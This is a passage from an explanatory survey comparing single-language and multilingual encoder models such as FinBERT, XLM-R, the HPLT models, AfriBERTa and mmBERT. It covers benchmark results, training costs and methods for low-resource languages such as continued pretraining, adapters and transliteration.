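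The amount of text in a language doesn't fully explain whether its own model beats mBERT. Finnish, with 97 million tokens, gained the most from its own model, rising from 87.6 with mBERT to 90.8, while Serbian, with almost exactly as much text, lost half a point. Belarusian lost the most, falling from 81.8 to 79.8. Its Wikipedia has only 34 million tokens, but mBERT also trained on Russian, a close relative with 565 million. Finnish has no such relative in mBERT's training data (the nearest is Estonian, with 38 million). Hungarian, Turkish and Vietnamese, which are similarly isolated, each gained about two points. One exception is Slovak, which has as little text as Belarusian and a close relative, Czech, in mBERT's training data, yet its own model did no worse than mBERT.

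FinBERT averaged 93.8 on the two Finnish treebanks that have training data. WikiBERT, trained only on Wikipedia, therefore achieved about half of FinBERT's gain over mBERT, and the other half required more text. Rust and colleagues trained their own Finnish model on Wikipedia and found nearly the same split.

The first half still doesn't isolate how much a language loses by sharing a model, because each WikiBERT also had its own vocabulary and trained for a million steps on its one language, far more training than any language received in mBERT, except perhaps the largest. The experiment does show how well a developer can do by training a separate model on one language's Wikipedia.

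Parsing scores also understate how much the models differ at filling in blanks. In English, WikiBERT and mBERT tied as parsers at 88.1, but the English-only model scored about nine points higher in the same group's later cloze test. A tie on a fine-tuned task therefore doesn't show that two models predict words equally well.

### Estonian, Hungarian and their smaller relatives

mBERT was already an old model by the time most languages had a BERT of their own, and developers could choose XLM-R instead. Kittask, Milintsevich and Sirts (2020), in *Evaluating Multilingual BERT for Estonian*, compared four multilingual models when Estonian had no BERT. XLM-R came out best overall. On the sentiment of newspaper paragraphs, it was right 74.5% of the time and mBERT 70.2%. The one task on which an older system stayed ahead was finding names, where a tagger that also used grammatical information scored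 90.8 and XLM-R at most 90.1. Kittask and colleagues recommended XLM-R for Estonian and expected a monolingual model to do better still.

Ács, Lévai and Kornai (2021), in *Evaluating Transferability of BERT Models on Uralic Languages*, tested an Estonian BERT alongside FinBERT and a Hungarian model. Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian belong to the Uralic family, which also includes a number of much smaller languages, most of them in Russia. The researchers trained small classifiers to predict grammatical features, such as the case of a noun or the tense of a verb, from each model's representation of a word. They ran 11 of these tests for Estonian, 16 for Finnish and 11 for Hungarian.

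Each monolingual model scored higher than the multilingual ones in its own language, but the lead over XLM-R was never statistically significant, and in Estonian the lead over mBERT wasn't either. Most scores were above 90% after fine-tuning, leaving little room for differences, and a significance test on 11 or 16 scores can easily miss a small difference. The monolingual models also came first at tagging parts of speech and finding names in their own languages, with the multilingual ones close behind.

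The monolingual models did much worse outside their own language. One reason is that they replace any word containing an unfamiliar letter with the "unknown" symbol, as mBERT does in Amharic. FinBERT's vocabulary lacks several accented Hungarian letters, so it loses 48% of distinct Hungarian words. It also loses 47% of distinct words in Northern Sámi and 97.5% in Erzya, which uses the Cyrillic alphabet. XLM-R's tokenizer drops only the unknown letter and keeps the rest of the word.

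Stripping the accents first reduced the damage, but how well a model transferred still didn't depend consistently on how closely the languages were related. The Hungarian model did better on Estonian than FinBERT did, although Finnish is a much closer relative of Estonian. English BERT did better than either, and on Finnish and Hungarian it roughly matched mBERT. FinBERT was the best model for tagging Karelian, which is very close to Finnish, but it was no better than XLM-R for Livvi, which is just as close. The Karelian and Livvi results come from tiny training sets (224 and 122 sentences), so they may be weak evidence about the languages themselves. Even so, the broader results give little support to the hope that a good Finnish model will also work well for neighbouring languages.

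### Large Finnish and Swedish models in 2025

Reunamo and colleagues published the most careful recent comparison for Finnish and Swedish in November 2025. They used EuroEval, a collection of tests for European languages that gives a model only 1,024 labelled examples per task. For each model, they searched for the best learning rate, then fine-tuned the model ten times and scored it on resampled test sets. The table compares two multilingual models with the larger of two Finnish BERTs and a large Swedish RoBERTa, which have 355 million parameters each. The ± figures show how much the scores varied.

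| Task | Single-language model (355 million) | XLM-R-large (561 million) | mmBERT-base (308 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish: is the sentence grammatical? | 58.8 ± 2.5 | 50.8 ± 3.8 | 21.5 ± 4.1 |
| Finnish: answering questions | 59.9 ± 1.2 | 56.7 ± 5.7 | 38.4 ± 2.4 |
| Finnish: finding names | 77.6 ± 1.4 | 84.3 ± 1.4 | 67.2 ± 3.3 |
| Finnish: sentiment | 91.7 ± 0.6 | 90.4 ± 1.1 | 80.7 ± 2.2 |
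| Swedish: is the sentence grammatical? | 76.2 ± 1.3 | 72.6 ± 2.8 | 63.6 ± 3.3 |
| Swedish: answering questions | 53.1 ± 0.9 | 47.9 ± 1.2 | 44.1 ± 1.6 |
| Swedish: finding names | 79.3 ± 2.3 | 79.1 ± 1.1 | 70.4 ± 1.8 |
| Swedish: sentiment | 77.4 ± 0.7 | 75.3 ± 0.6 | 66.9 ± 2.8 |

The grammaticality and sentiment scores are correlations, scaled so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. The scores for names and questions are F1 scores.

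The single-language models have the higher average on seven of the eight tasks, but only some of those leads are clearly larger than the variation in scores. The Finnish model's eight-point lead on grammaticality and the Swedish model's five-point lead on questions both are. The Finnish lead on questions is not, because XLM-R's score varied by almost six points in either direction. The models tie on Swedish names. XLM-R-large is clearly better on Finnish names, and oddly the smaller Finnish BERT (125 million parameters, 82.0 ± 1.3) comes closer to it than the larger one does. Reunamo and colleagues write that multilingual encoders do worse than their monolingual equivalents, but their own Finnish name scores are a counterexample.

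XLM-R-large has 1.6 times as many parameters as the large Finnish model, which makes the single-language results look more impressive than they are. Nearly all of the extra parameters are in its embedding table, which stores 1,024 numbers for each of 250,000 vocabulary entries. The table takes up 256 million parameters and leaves 305 million for everything else. If the Finnish model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 entries, like the first FinBERT, its table takes up 51 million and leaves 304 million. The layers that process context are therefore about the same size in both models, but XLM-R-large shares them among a hundred languages.

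mmBERT-base, the newer multilingual model from Marone and colleagues, trails everywhere in the table. The smaller Finnish BERT also beat it on all four Finnish tasks, by between 9 and 26 points, with less than half the parameters. Part of this may come from the tiny training sets, because mmBERT does well elsewhere. *MrBERT* (2026) reports an average of 77.8 for mmBERT and 75.4 for the smaller XLM-R on a broad multilingual benchmark. The comparison in the table also sets mmBERT's base version against the large version of XLM-R.

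The gaps are widest in English. DeBERTaV3-large, an English model with 434 million parameters, scored 81.4 on question answering against 70.4 for XLM-R-large, and 74.3 on grammaticality against 34.3 ± 15.6. The smaller DeBERTaV3, with 184 million parameters, also beat XLM-R-large on all four English tasks. DeBERTaV3 is a newer design, so the number of languages can't be the only reason for its lead. But the result is consistent with mBERT's results in Wu and Dredze's survey, where English was one of the languages that lost most from sharing a model with others.

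Reunamo and colleagues' Finnish ModernBERT models fall between monolingual and broadly multilingual ones. They cover Finnish, Swedish, English, Northern Sámi and Latin, and just over half of their training text is Finnish. The team designed them for a country where people mix Finnish, Swedish and English. One of the largest versions, with 475 million parameters, came close to the Finnish BERT on grammaticality (56.7 ± 3.4) but scored far lower than it on question answering (44.9). The team suspects the cause is a setting that makes nearby word positions hard to tell apart.

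The new Finnish ModernBERTs are strongest on long documents. They can take in 8,000 to 16,000 tokens at a time, while FinBERT and XLM-R can take in only 512. In a test of retrieving the right long document for a query, the best of them scored 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.17 for XLM-R-large and 0.07 for mmBERT-base. The test included no Finnish-only model, but FinBERT, like XLM-R, would have had to cut the documents short. The best model for single Finnish sentences may therefore not be the best for long documents such as hospital records.

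### Encoders for nearly sixty languages

Finnish researchers have been unusually active, so results for Finnish may not carry over to other languages. The European project HPLT, which collects text from web archives, has made a much broader comparison possible. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (Burchell, de Gibert et al., 2025) presents masked language models for 52 languages, trained on the project's second release of text. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev et al., 2025) presents nearly 60 more, trained on the third release with a newer method that combines hiding words with left-to-right prediction.

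The single-language models usually parsed slightly better than XLM-R. By a count of the published scores, the HPLT 3.0 models beat XLM-R in 40 of 45 languages, tied in one and lost in Galician, Icelandic, Thai and Chinese. The average gain was 0.6 points, excluding Maltese. In Maltese, which XLM-R was not trained on, the HPLT model scored 88.5, compared with 78.5 for XLM-R and 86.6 for mmBERT. Among the languages that XLM-R covers, Armenian (2.4 points) and Turkish (1.9) gained the most. *TabiBERT* (2025), which introduced a Turkish encoder, argues that broad multilingual models struggle with languages whose words take many forms, and the Turkish result is consistent with that.

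Belarusian lost the most from having its own model in the WikiBERT experiment, but a later monolingual model does better than the multilingual ones. Burchell and colleagues trained it on web text, and it scored 91.7, ahead of XLM-R at 89.9 and mBERT at 88.1. With more text in a small language, a monolingual model can evidently overtake a multilingual one that also learns from related languages.

In tests of name recognition, however, mBERT beat the newest HPLT models in 30 of the 44 languages where its score was usable. The test was WikiAnn, whose Wikipedia sentences may favour mBERT. The older HPLT models beat mBERT in 31 of 41 languages. Their training text contained many repeated copies of Wikipedia pages, most of which Oepen and colleagues removed for the third release. More than 20 of the older HPLT collections drew at least a quarter of their documents from Wikipedia, compared with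 only seven of the newer ones. WikiAnn scores probably depend partly on familiarity with Wikipedia, so training on a better mix of text can lower them.

A few of the baseline scores also look like failed runs. mBERT scored 2.2 for names in English and 0.1 in Chinese, and XLM-R scored 4.7 in Georgian. Burchell and colleagues summarised their results as win rates, so a failed baseline run counts as a win for the single-language model, even if it might not have beaten a baseline that ran properly.

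MultiBLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs, is the closest thing to a recent direct test of masked models' prediction in many languages. Jumelet and colleagues had used it only on left-to-right models. Oepen and colleagues added scoring for masked models, drawing on Kauf and Ivanova's work. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the grammatical sentence higher.

| Language | XLM-R | mmBERT | HPLT 2.0, one language | HPLT 3.0, one language |
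|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faroese | 72.8 | 87.9 | 99.1 | 98.3 |
| Welsh | 87.6 | 86.8 | 93.5 | 99.6 |
| Icelandic | 91.5 | 93.0 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Finnish | 96.3 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 99.3 |
| Turkish | 91.0 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 98.0 |
| Hebrew | 90.3 | 91.9 | 74.5 | 95.9 |
| Spanish | 96.3 | 96.4 | 75.7 | 98.0 |
| English | 96.9 | 97.3 | 90.3 | 96.1 |

The newest single-language models beat XLM-R in 39 of 41 languages, all except English and Swedish. In Turkish, the single-language model scored 98 against XLM-R's 91, so it made fewer than a quarter as many mistakes. These gains are larger than those in parsing, which again suggests that fine-tuned scores hide differences in prediction.

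The older HPLT 2.0 models (third column) were also trained on one language each, but they beat XLM-R in only 11 of the 38 languages with both scores and lost in 25. They won in Welsh, Basque, Icelandic, Faroese and Georgian, among others, but in none of the world's largest languages. The older Spanish model trailed XLM-R by more than 20 points on minimal pairs, yet slightly beat it at parsing (93.4 against 93.0). Both generations of models are monolingual, so the difference in their results must come from the text or the training method, and Oepen and colleagues changed both.

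The same project trained 57 single-language T5 models, which read a text with gaps and write out the missing parts. Each has about 275 million parameters. On minimal pairs they beat mT5-xxl, the largest version of Google's multilingual equivalent, in 29 of 42 languages, although mT5-xxl is many times their size. mT5-xxl did better in the other 13, which include English, German, French, Spanish, Russian, Italian and Portuguese. In Estonian the small model scored 97.3 and mT5-xxl scored 85.7. So a very large multilingual model can make up for being shared among many languages in the languages that supply most of its text, but much less so in the others.

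Large languages can still benefit from specialised models of moderate size. *MrBERT* includes Spanish and Catalan versions with 150 million parameters each. On benchmarks in their own languages, they score higher than multilingual models with around 300 million parameters, averaging 89.8 and 85.5.

### What a model per language costs

Training an encoder can now take fewer GPU-hours than it did in 2019, when each of FinBERT's two versions took about 2,300 (eight GPUs for about twelve days). Burchell and colleagues trained each of their encoders in about 630 GPU-hours, using 64 newer GPUs for about ten hours. The largest Finnish ModernBERT took about 9,600 GPU-hours, but it processed far more text.

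Reunamo and colleagues converted that last figure to a cost of at least €9,366, based on renting current hardware at €1.67 an hour and allowing for its higher speed. The same conversion gives about €600 for one HPLT encoder. Both estimates cover only the GPU time for training, not debugging, evaluation or the work of collecting and cleaning the text, which for FinBERT meant discarding 10 billion tokens.

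The work of maintaining separate models for each language adds up faster than the work of training them. A company that sorts customer messages in 24 languages and needs five different classifiers would fine-tune and maintain five models if it used one multilingual base model, but 120 if it used a separate base model for each language. If each of those 24 base models were the size of the smaller Finnish BERT, together they would have 3 billion parameters, five times as many as XLM-R-large.

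The models also go out of date. The HPLT project has released three generations of encoders, and the newest is not always the best. Oepen and colleagues advise checking the scores for each combination of language and task, so a developer with 24 languages has 24 such decisions to make, and may have to repeat them after the next release.

A single-language model also can't use labelled data from other languages. A company with 10,000 labelled messages in English and none in Finnish can fine-tune XLM-R on the English ones and use it on Finnish. With FinBERT, it would first have to get labelled Finnish examples, by labelling or translation. The losses that Ács and colleagues measured show that a single-language model offers little outside its own language. This is a limitation even in Finland, where one message may mix three languages.

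Finally, someone has to check that the text is in the right language. Speakers who checked samples of HPLT 3.0 found that 66% to 75% of the documents labelled Bosnian were in another language, mostly Serbian, and that a fifth to a third of those labelled Asturian were in another language, often Spanish. Oepen and colleagues therefore trained no encoders for either language. In up to 25 of the smaller languages, more than half of the documents came from biblical websites, so a model trained on them would learn mainly the language of scripture. The project also left out any language with fewer than about 250,000 documents.

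## What works for a language with too little text for its own model?

Most of the world's languages have less text than the HPLT project required for training an encoder. For these languages, further training an existing model has usually worked better than training a new one from scratch. A new model can still be competitive if it is trained on several languages together. Researchers at the University of Waterloo built a good one for eleven African languages from less than a gigabyte of text.

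### Four languages on one graphics card

Wu and Dredze, who surveyed mBERT in 99 languages, also asked whether sharing a model with large languages lowers results for small ones. If it does, a model trained only on the small language's part of the same Wikipedia text should beat mBERT. They trained four such models each for Latvian, Afrikaans, Mongolian and Yoruba. One was a standard BERT with twelve layers and 30,000 vocabulary entries. The others used six layers, 10,000 entries, or shorter passages in larger batches. The table gives F1 scores for finding names.

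| | Latvian | Afrikaans | Mongolian | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the Wikipedia | 21.8 million | 28.8 million | 6.4 million | 0.9 million |
| Older system, no pretraining | 92.1 | 85.7 | 76.4 | 94.0 |
| mBERT | 93.9 | 93.4 | 64.7 | 80.5 |
| Single-language model, standard setting | 93.0 | 90.9 | 56.2 | 72.6 |
| Single-language model, best of four settings | 93.4 | 91.8 | 58.9 | 80.2 |
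| Model for the language and a relative | 93.2 | 91.9 | – | – |

(Elsewhere in the same paper the older system's Afrikaans score is 94.0. That is also its Yoruba score, so it is probably a slip.)

No single-language model beat mBERT at finding names. Wu and Dredze also tested tagging and parsing in Latvian and Afrikaans, where a single-language model won only at Latvian tagging, by 95.8% to 95.7%. So sharing a model with a hundred other languages did not hold these four languages back, and if anything it helped them. Wu and Dredze concluded that the problem was too little text, or a training method that needs too much of it.

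Each model trained for only about 20 hours on one graphics card, though, less than a hundredth of the time that FinBERT took. The Latvian and Afrikaans models were still getting better at predicting hidden words when training stopped, so longer training might have closed their gap to mBERT, which was under two points at recognising names in both languages. The WikiBERT models, which matched mBERT at parsing even in small languages, trained for about nine times as many steps. Longer training would not have helped the Mongolian and Yoruba models, which had already begun to memorise their text.

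The last row of the table shows models trained on two related languages at once, Latvian with Lithuanian and Afrikaans with Dutch. Compared with the standard single-language model, adding Dutch raised Afrikaans scores by 1.0 point at finding names and 1.7 at parsing, while adding Lithuanian raised Latvian scores by only 0.2 on each. Afrikaans may have gained more because it descends from Dutch, or because the Dutch Wikipedia is more than ten times the size of the Afrikaans one, whereas the Lithuanian Wikipedia is about as big as the Latvian. Both models scored below mBERT except in Latvian tagging. Mongolian and Yoruba had no partner language because neither has a close relative among mBERT's languages.

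### How much other languages' text is worth

For *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, Tyler Chang and three colleagues trained nearly 2,000 single-language models and more than 8,400 multilingual ones, covering 252 languages. Each multilingual model was trained on text in one target language and equal amounts of text from ten others, either the most similar to it or the least similar.

They expressed the results in a convenient unit. For each language they fitted a curve to the single-language models' scores,

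score = c − a × x^(−b)

where *x* is the logarithm of the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants. Reading the curve backwards turns a multilingual model's score into the number of tokens that a single-language model of the same size would have needed to match it.

For a target language with only a million tokens, adding 100 million tokens of similar languages gave the best result. It helped as much as 33% more text in the target language, or about 330,000 tokens (roughly three novels). Text from dissimilar languages helped as much as 22% more. Adding just 10 million tokens made almost no difference, and going from 100 million to a billion brought no further gain.

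A language with 10 million tokens of its own text benefited from added text in other languages only in the largest models (about 45 million parameters). With a billion tokens, it always did worse. In that case, adding a billion tokens from other languages did as much harm as removing 63% of the language's own text, or 88% in the smallest models. Grammatical similarity to the added languages explained about 24% of the variation in how much a language with little text gained. Geographic closeness and shared vocabulary together explained only 2 percentage points more.

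These models predict the next word from left to right, so the percentages may not hold for masked models. They are also at most a quarter of mBERT's size, and each target language kept its own vocabulary, whereas mBERT's languages share one. Related languages do seem to help masked models too, since Wu and Dredze's models gained from them. The gain is modest, though, so where someone can scan or type up a few books, that may help as much as a hundred million tokens from other languages.

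*Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), a later project by largely the same group, trained 1,154 small left-to-right models for 350 languages and compared them with multilingual models more than ten times their size. The table gives the average total loss on the second half of each test sentence. The bigram model is a very crude baseline that predicts each token from the one before it.

| Text for the Goldfish model | Languages | Goldfish (up to 125 million parameters) | Bigram model | XGLM (4.5 billion) | MaLA-500 (10 billion) |
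|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | 73 | 76.9 | 112.3 | 78.6 | 84.7 |
| 100 MB | 22 | 102.7 | 132.6 | 143.9 | 121.7 |
| 10 MB or less | 5 | 130.5 | 148.3 | 183.1 | 135.0 |

In the two lower groups, XGLM, with 4.5 billion parameters, did worse than a model that only counts pairs of tokens. But XGLM had hardly any text in some of these languages. Its training data held 71 GB of Norwegian but only 0.01 GB of Quechua, which has more native speakers. BLOOM, another large model, had 0.07 MB of Akan. Chang and colleagues searched for text in each language, so their models did better partly because they had more of it. The comparison shows that nominal support for a language can mean almost nothing, but not that a multilingual model trained on the same text would have done worse than theirs.

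Small single-language models also have limits. Given the prompt "Goldfish are", the English model trained on 5 MB kept repeating "of the most". The 1 GB model produced "are a species of fish that are found in the sea", which is good English but false. The Goldfish models averaged 78.8% on minimal pairs, slightly ahead of a billion-parameter multilingual model at 78.0%. On a reading test with four possible answers, they scored 28.2%, barely better than guessing. Multilingual models of up to 1.7 billion parameters were also barely better than guessing.

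### Eleven African languages in one gigabyte

A middle course between a model for one language and a model for a hundred is to train a new model on a small group of languages that are all short of text. Ogueji, Zhu and Lin (2021) did this in *Small Data?* with AfriBERTa, a masked model for eleven African languages. AfriBERTa was trained on 0.94 GB of text, compared with about 2,400 GB for XLM-R. The text came mainly from BBC News, with some from Common Crawl that the researchers cleaned by hand.

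The scores are F1 on MasakhaNER, a set of news sentences in which speakers of ten African languages marked the names. The models are the largest AfriBERTa (126 million parameters) and the smaller version of XLM-R (270 million).

| Language | In AfriBERTa's training text? | No pretraining | mBERT | XLM-R | AfriBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | yes | 52.9 | 0.0 | 71.0 | 73.8 |
| Hausa | yes | 83.7 | 87.3 | 89.4 | 90.2 |
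| Igbo | yes | 78.5 | 85.1 | 84.5 | 87.4 |
| Kinyarwanda | yes | 64.6 | 71.0 | 73.9 | 73.8 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | yes | 66.4 | 87.8 | 87.4 | 85.7 |
| Swahili | yes | 79.3 | 86.4 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| Yoruba | yes | 67.1 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 81.3 |
| Luganda | no | 74.3 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 78.9 |
| Luo | no | 66.4 | 72.7 | 75.1 | 70.2 |
| Wolof | no | 60.4 | 66.1 | 64.4 | 61.8 |

AfriBERTa and XLM-R averaged nearly the same score, 79.1 and 79.2. AfriBERTa led in five of the seven languages it had trained on and trailed in all three that it hadn't. It had trained on Nigerian Pidgin but didn't lead there, which makes sense because Pidgin's vocabulary is mostly English and the large models had trained on plenty of English.

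The Yoruba row also differs from Wu and Dredze's result. Here mBERT beats a system without pretraining by more than 11 points, whereas on their test it lost to one by more than 13. The difference probably comes from the test sentences, which were from Yoruba Wikipedia in their test and from the news in this one. So the advice to avoid mBERT in the smallest languages rests on a test that may have been unusually easy for simpler systems.

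*Mini But Mighty* (Ògúnrẹ̀mí, Jurafsky and Manning, 2023) tests whether small models do better when their languages are related. It compares a model trained only on Bantu languages (260 MB of text) and another trained on five Volta-Niger languages, including Yoruba and Igbo (107 MB), with versions of AfriBERTa cut down to the same amount of text. The paper also tests the wider Niger-Congo family. The models for related languages scored higher in all ten comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.9 points.

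That result may reflect the amount of text per language as well as relatedness. Cutting AfriBERTa's corpus to 107 MB left it about 3 MB of Yoruba, while the Volta-Niger model kept all 27 MB. The full AfriBERTa is a better comparison because it had the same Yoruba text, plus more than 800 MB in other languages. The extra text from less related languages made almost no difference in Yoruba, where the two models scored 86.4 and 86.1 for sentiment and 79.7 and 79.9 for topics.

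### Continuing from an existing model

Continued pretraining starts from the parameters of a finished model and resumes masked training on text in the target language. *Comparing Pre-Training Schemes for Luxembourgish BERT Models* (Lothritz, Ezzini and colleagues, 2023) gives the most direct comparison with training from scratch. All its Luxembourgish models were trained on the same 12 million sentences. Half were real Luxembourgish, and half were German sentences in which a program had replaced common words with Luxembourgish ones. One model started from random parameters, one from mBERT and one from GottBERT, a German model. The scores are F1.

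| Task | mBERT as released | GottBERT as released | New model | Continued from mBERT | Continued from GottBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 88.6 | 90.2 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| Names | 68.9 | 66.1 | 70.0 | 71.7 | 72.6 |
| Bank customers' requests | 46.0 | 57.4 | 72.5 | 76.0 | 76.2 |
| News topics | 90.0 | 87.1 | 91.8 | 90.6 | 90.0 |
| Where to put "net" ("not") | 80.4 | 24.8 | 85.9 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
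| Sentiment of readers' comments | 61.2 | 63.6 | 66.6 | 66.4 | 65.1 |

In the study's nine tasks, the model continued from mBERT beat the new model in five, and the model continued from GottBERT beat it in six. Lothritz and colleagues overstate this advantage when they write that the continued models won in almost all tasks. The German model, GottBERT, is the better starting point for names and requests, as one would expect given how closely German is related to Luxembourgish. It tagged Luxembourgish parts of speech best without having trained on any Luxembourgish. The gap between the first two columns and the rest stands out most. Training on Luxembourgish text raised the score on customers' requests by up to 30 points, and the choice of starting point then changed it by less than 4.

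Many languages have fewer than twelve million sentences of text. Abteen Ebrahimi and Katharina Kann continued training XLM-R on New Testament translations in 1,600 languages. According to *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (Dinh, Vo and colleagues, 2026), this improved tagging by 17.7% and named-entity recognition by 6.3 points, and it worked better than more complicated methods when there was very little text.

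*Adapting Pre-trained Language Models to African Languages via Multilingual Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2022) adapts a single model to many languages together, because a separate copy for each language takes up a lot of disk space and can no longer transfer what it learns in one language to another. The resulting model, AfroXLMR, is XLM-R trained further on 20 languages, 17 of them African, according to *The Impact of Data Corruption on Named Entity Recognition for Low-resourced Languages* (2022). *AfroLM* (2022) instead presents a model trained from scratch on 23 African languages. It came close to AfroXLMR and beat mBERT, AfriBERTa and the smaller XLM-R, with a fourteenth of the text that its competitors used.

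### Lower loss, useless model

The quickest way to check continued pretraining is to see whether the model has become better at predicting hidden words. Dinh and colleagues found that this check can be badly misleading. They collected 44,367 news articles in Cham, Khmer and Tay-Nung, three languages of Vietnam. Cham usually appears online in Latin letters, Khmer has its own script, and Tay-Nung uses a Latin-based spelling. They continued pretraining mBERT, XLM-R and RemBERT (another multilingual encoder from Google) on this text, then fine-tuned each model to sort articles into 28 categories. Macro-F1 averages the score over the categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones.

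| Model | Masked-word loss, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Macro-F1, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 3.31 → 0.85 | 74.1% → 80.2% | 46 → 51 |
| XLM-R | 2.37 → 0.89 | 77.6% → 81.7% | 32 → 56 |
| RemBERT | 12.76 → 1.54 | 1.8% → 14.5% | 0.1 → 0.5 |
| Dinh and colleagues' model | – | 1.8% → 92.1% | 0.1 → 71 |

RemBERT's loss fell by far the most, yet the model scored only 1.8% at sorting articles into 28 categories. Dinh and colleagues suspect that it had learned to complete fragments of words, since its vocabulary split 45% of Tay-Nung into continuation pieces. A fault in the fine-tuning seems just as likely, because random guessing would score higher.

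Their own model starts from RemBERT, with vocabulary entries added for the three languages. Instead of masked training, it uses the method that worked best for Latvian, in which the model learns to spot words that a smaller network has swapped. This method can easily fail when the languages use different scripts. If the smaller network puts a Khmer word in a Cham sentence, the larger one can spot it from the letters alone and learns nothing about Cham. So replacements must be in the right script and neither too close in meaning to the original nor too far from it. The smaller network also trains alone for the first two passes through the text.

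The model has a large lead over XLM-R, but removing either the script filter or the gradual start cut its accuracy to 3%. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the other models got extra vocabulary entries, so it is hard to tell how much of the lead comes from the new training method.

### A small module for each language

Continued pretraining changes all of a model's parameters, and as the model learns the new language it can lose some of what it knew about the others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The modular models that Pfeiffer and colleagues built avoid it, because each language has modules of its own. A typical module takes the list of numbers *h* for a token and computes

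h′ = h + U × f(D × h)

Here *D* shrinks the 768 numbers to a shorter list, *f* is a simple function applied to each number, and *U* expands the list back to 768. If the short list has 384 numbers, *D* and *U* together have about 590,000 parameters. Twelve layers have about 7.1 million, which matches the 7 million per language in Pfeiffer and colleagues' model.

To add a language, a developer trains only its module and keeps the shared parameters fixed, so performance on the other languages can't get worse. Modules also save space. Twenty separately adapted copies of the smaller XLM-R would have 5.4 billion parameters, while one copy with twenty modules of this size would have about 410 million. Dinh and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which such modules matched or beat full retraining of mBERT and XLM-R at finding names and judging sentiment. However, the frozen shared layers can't adapt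 to a language very unlike the ones the model was trained on.

### Borrowing a neighbour's script

A model can't use text in letters that its vocabulary lacks. Developers can add entries to the vocabulary, as Zheng did for Amharic, or rewrite the text in a script the model already handles. Benjamin Muller and colleagues converted Uyghur and Sorani Kurdish into Latin letters before continuing mBERT's training and got much better results than with the original scripts.

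Chakma has about a million speakers and its own script, but much of its literature uses the Bangla script, which appears in the Bangla text used to train mBERT and XLM-R. Khisa and colleagues scanned four Chakma books and corrected 4,570 sentences by hand. They continued training six models on about 2,900 of these sentences and tested them on about 1,100 others.

| Model | Hidden tokens correct before | After |
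|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 46.2% | 73.5% |
| DeBERTaV3 (English) | 0.0% | 72.1% |
| mBERT | 48.4% | 70.0% |
| Bangla BERT | 29.9% | 54.5% |
| IndicBERT (languages of India) | 17.5% | 45.4% |

The multilingual models beat the Bangla model, although Bangla is closely related to Chakma. The gains are large for so little training text, and the English model's result is a reason to distrust them. It could not predict any tokens at first, and 2,900 sentences could hardly have taught it a language and a script. It had about twice as many hidden tokens to predict as XLM-R in the same test, so it was probably splitting words into very small pieces that are easy to guess from their neighbours. The corrected sentences also came from only two books, so the training and test sentences shared characters, names and an author's habits. A test on whole words from another book would show how much Chakma the models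 had learned.

Khisa and colleagues also trained and tested models on uncorrected scans, and XLM-R's accuracy dropped to about 30%. They take this as proof that clean text matters, but the model trained on clean text did no better on uncorrected scans (29%), so errors in the test text may account for most of the drop.

### Adding 1,700 languages at the end

Marone and colleagues trained mmBERT in three phases and left out most small languages until training was nearly finished.

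| Phase | Tokens | Languages | Exponent for mixing languages | Tokens hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 2.3 trillion | 60 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Middle | 600 billion | 110 | 0.5 | 15% |
| Last | 100 billion | 1,833 | 0.3 | 5% |

In the last phase, the training program makes progressively smaller changes to the parameters until they settle. Marone and colleagues wanted to avoid training on a tiny collection of text more than about five times, since small collections are often of poor quality. They also expected the model to learn a new language quickly once it had learned a related one, such as Faroese after Icelandic.

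To test the plan, they ran the last phase once with the 110 languages of the middle phase and once with all 1,833, then fine-tuned both models on question answering with only English examples. Using all the languages raised the F1 score by 15.4 points (26%) in Faroese and 12.1 points (68%) in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. Tigrinya must therefore have gone from about 18 to about 30, which is still poor. Although Tigrinya is related to Amharic, the model evidently had much less to build on than in Faroese.

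The experiment shows that some text in a language is better than none. It doesn't show that adding the text late is better than adding it at the start, because no version of mmBERT was trained on Faroese from the start. Marone and colleagues did not have the computing time to train the whole model twice.

On questions about a Faroese text, mmBERT also beat two large general-purpose models, scoring 6 points more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (69.8) and about 8 more than OpenAI's o3 (67.7). The paper's abstract describes this comparison as classification. Google and OpenAI have released much stronger models since. On Faroese minimal pairs, mmBERT was well behind the single-language HPLT models, so for grammar, a monolingual model was still the better choice in a language with enough web text to train one.

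### Choosing by amount of text and by relatives

No experiment has compared all these methods on the same languages, so the table below is a rough guide. "Relative" means a closely related language with plenty of text and an existing model that covers it.

| Text in the language | With a large relative | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| A few thousand sentences | Continue a multilingual model, in the relative's script if necessary (Chakma) | Use a model that already includes the language, and put the effort into finding more text |
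| One million to 100 million tokens | Continue the relative's own model or a multilingual one (Luxembourgish) | Continue a multilingual model with added vocabulary, or train a small one with other languages of the region (Yoruba) |
| Over 100 million tokens | Compare a new single-language model with a continued one | Train a single-language model (Finnish, Hungarian) |

The best approach depends on the task. A related language helps most with tagging and parsing, because its sentences are built in similar ways. It helps less with filling blanks, where the model has to produce the target language's own words. For example, Afrikaans gained more from Dutch in parsing than in finding names. FinBERT's lead on forum posts suggests that the kind of text matters too.

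The token count should include only text that is really in the language. If the labels are as unreliable as HPLT's were for Bosnian, a language could belong a row higher in the table than its count suggests. AfriBERTa's training data has 4.4 million tokens of Yoruba, most of them from a single news site. That is too little to train a good Yoruba-only model, but almost five times as much text as the Yoruba Wikipedia has.
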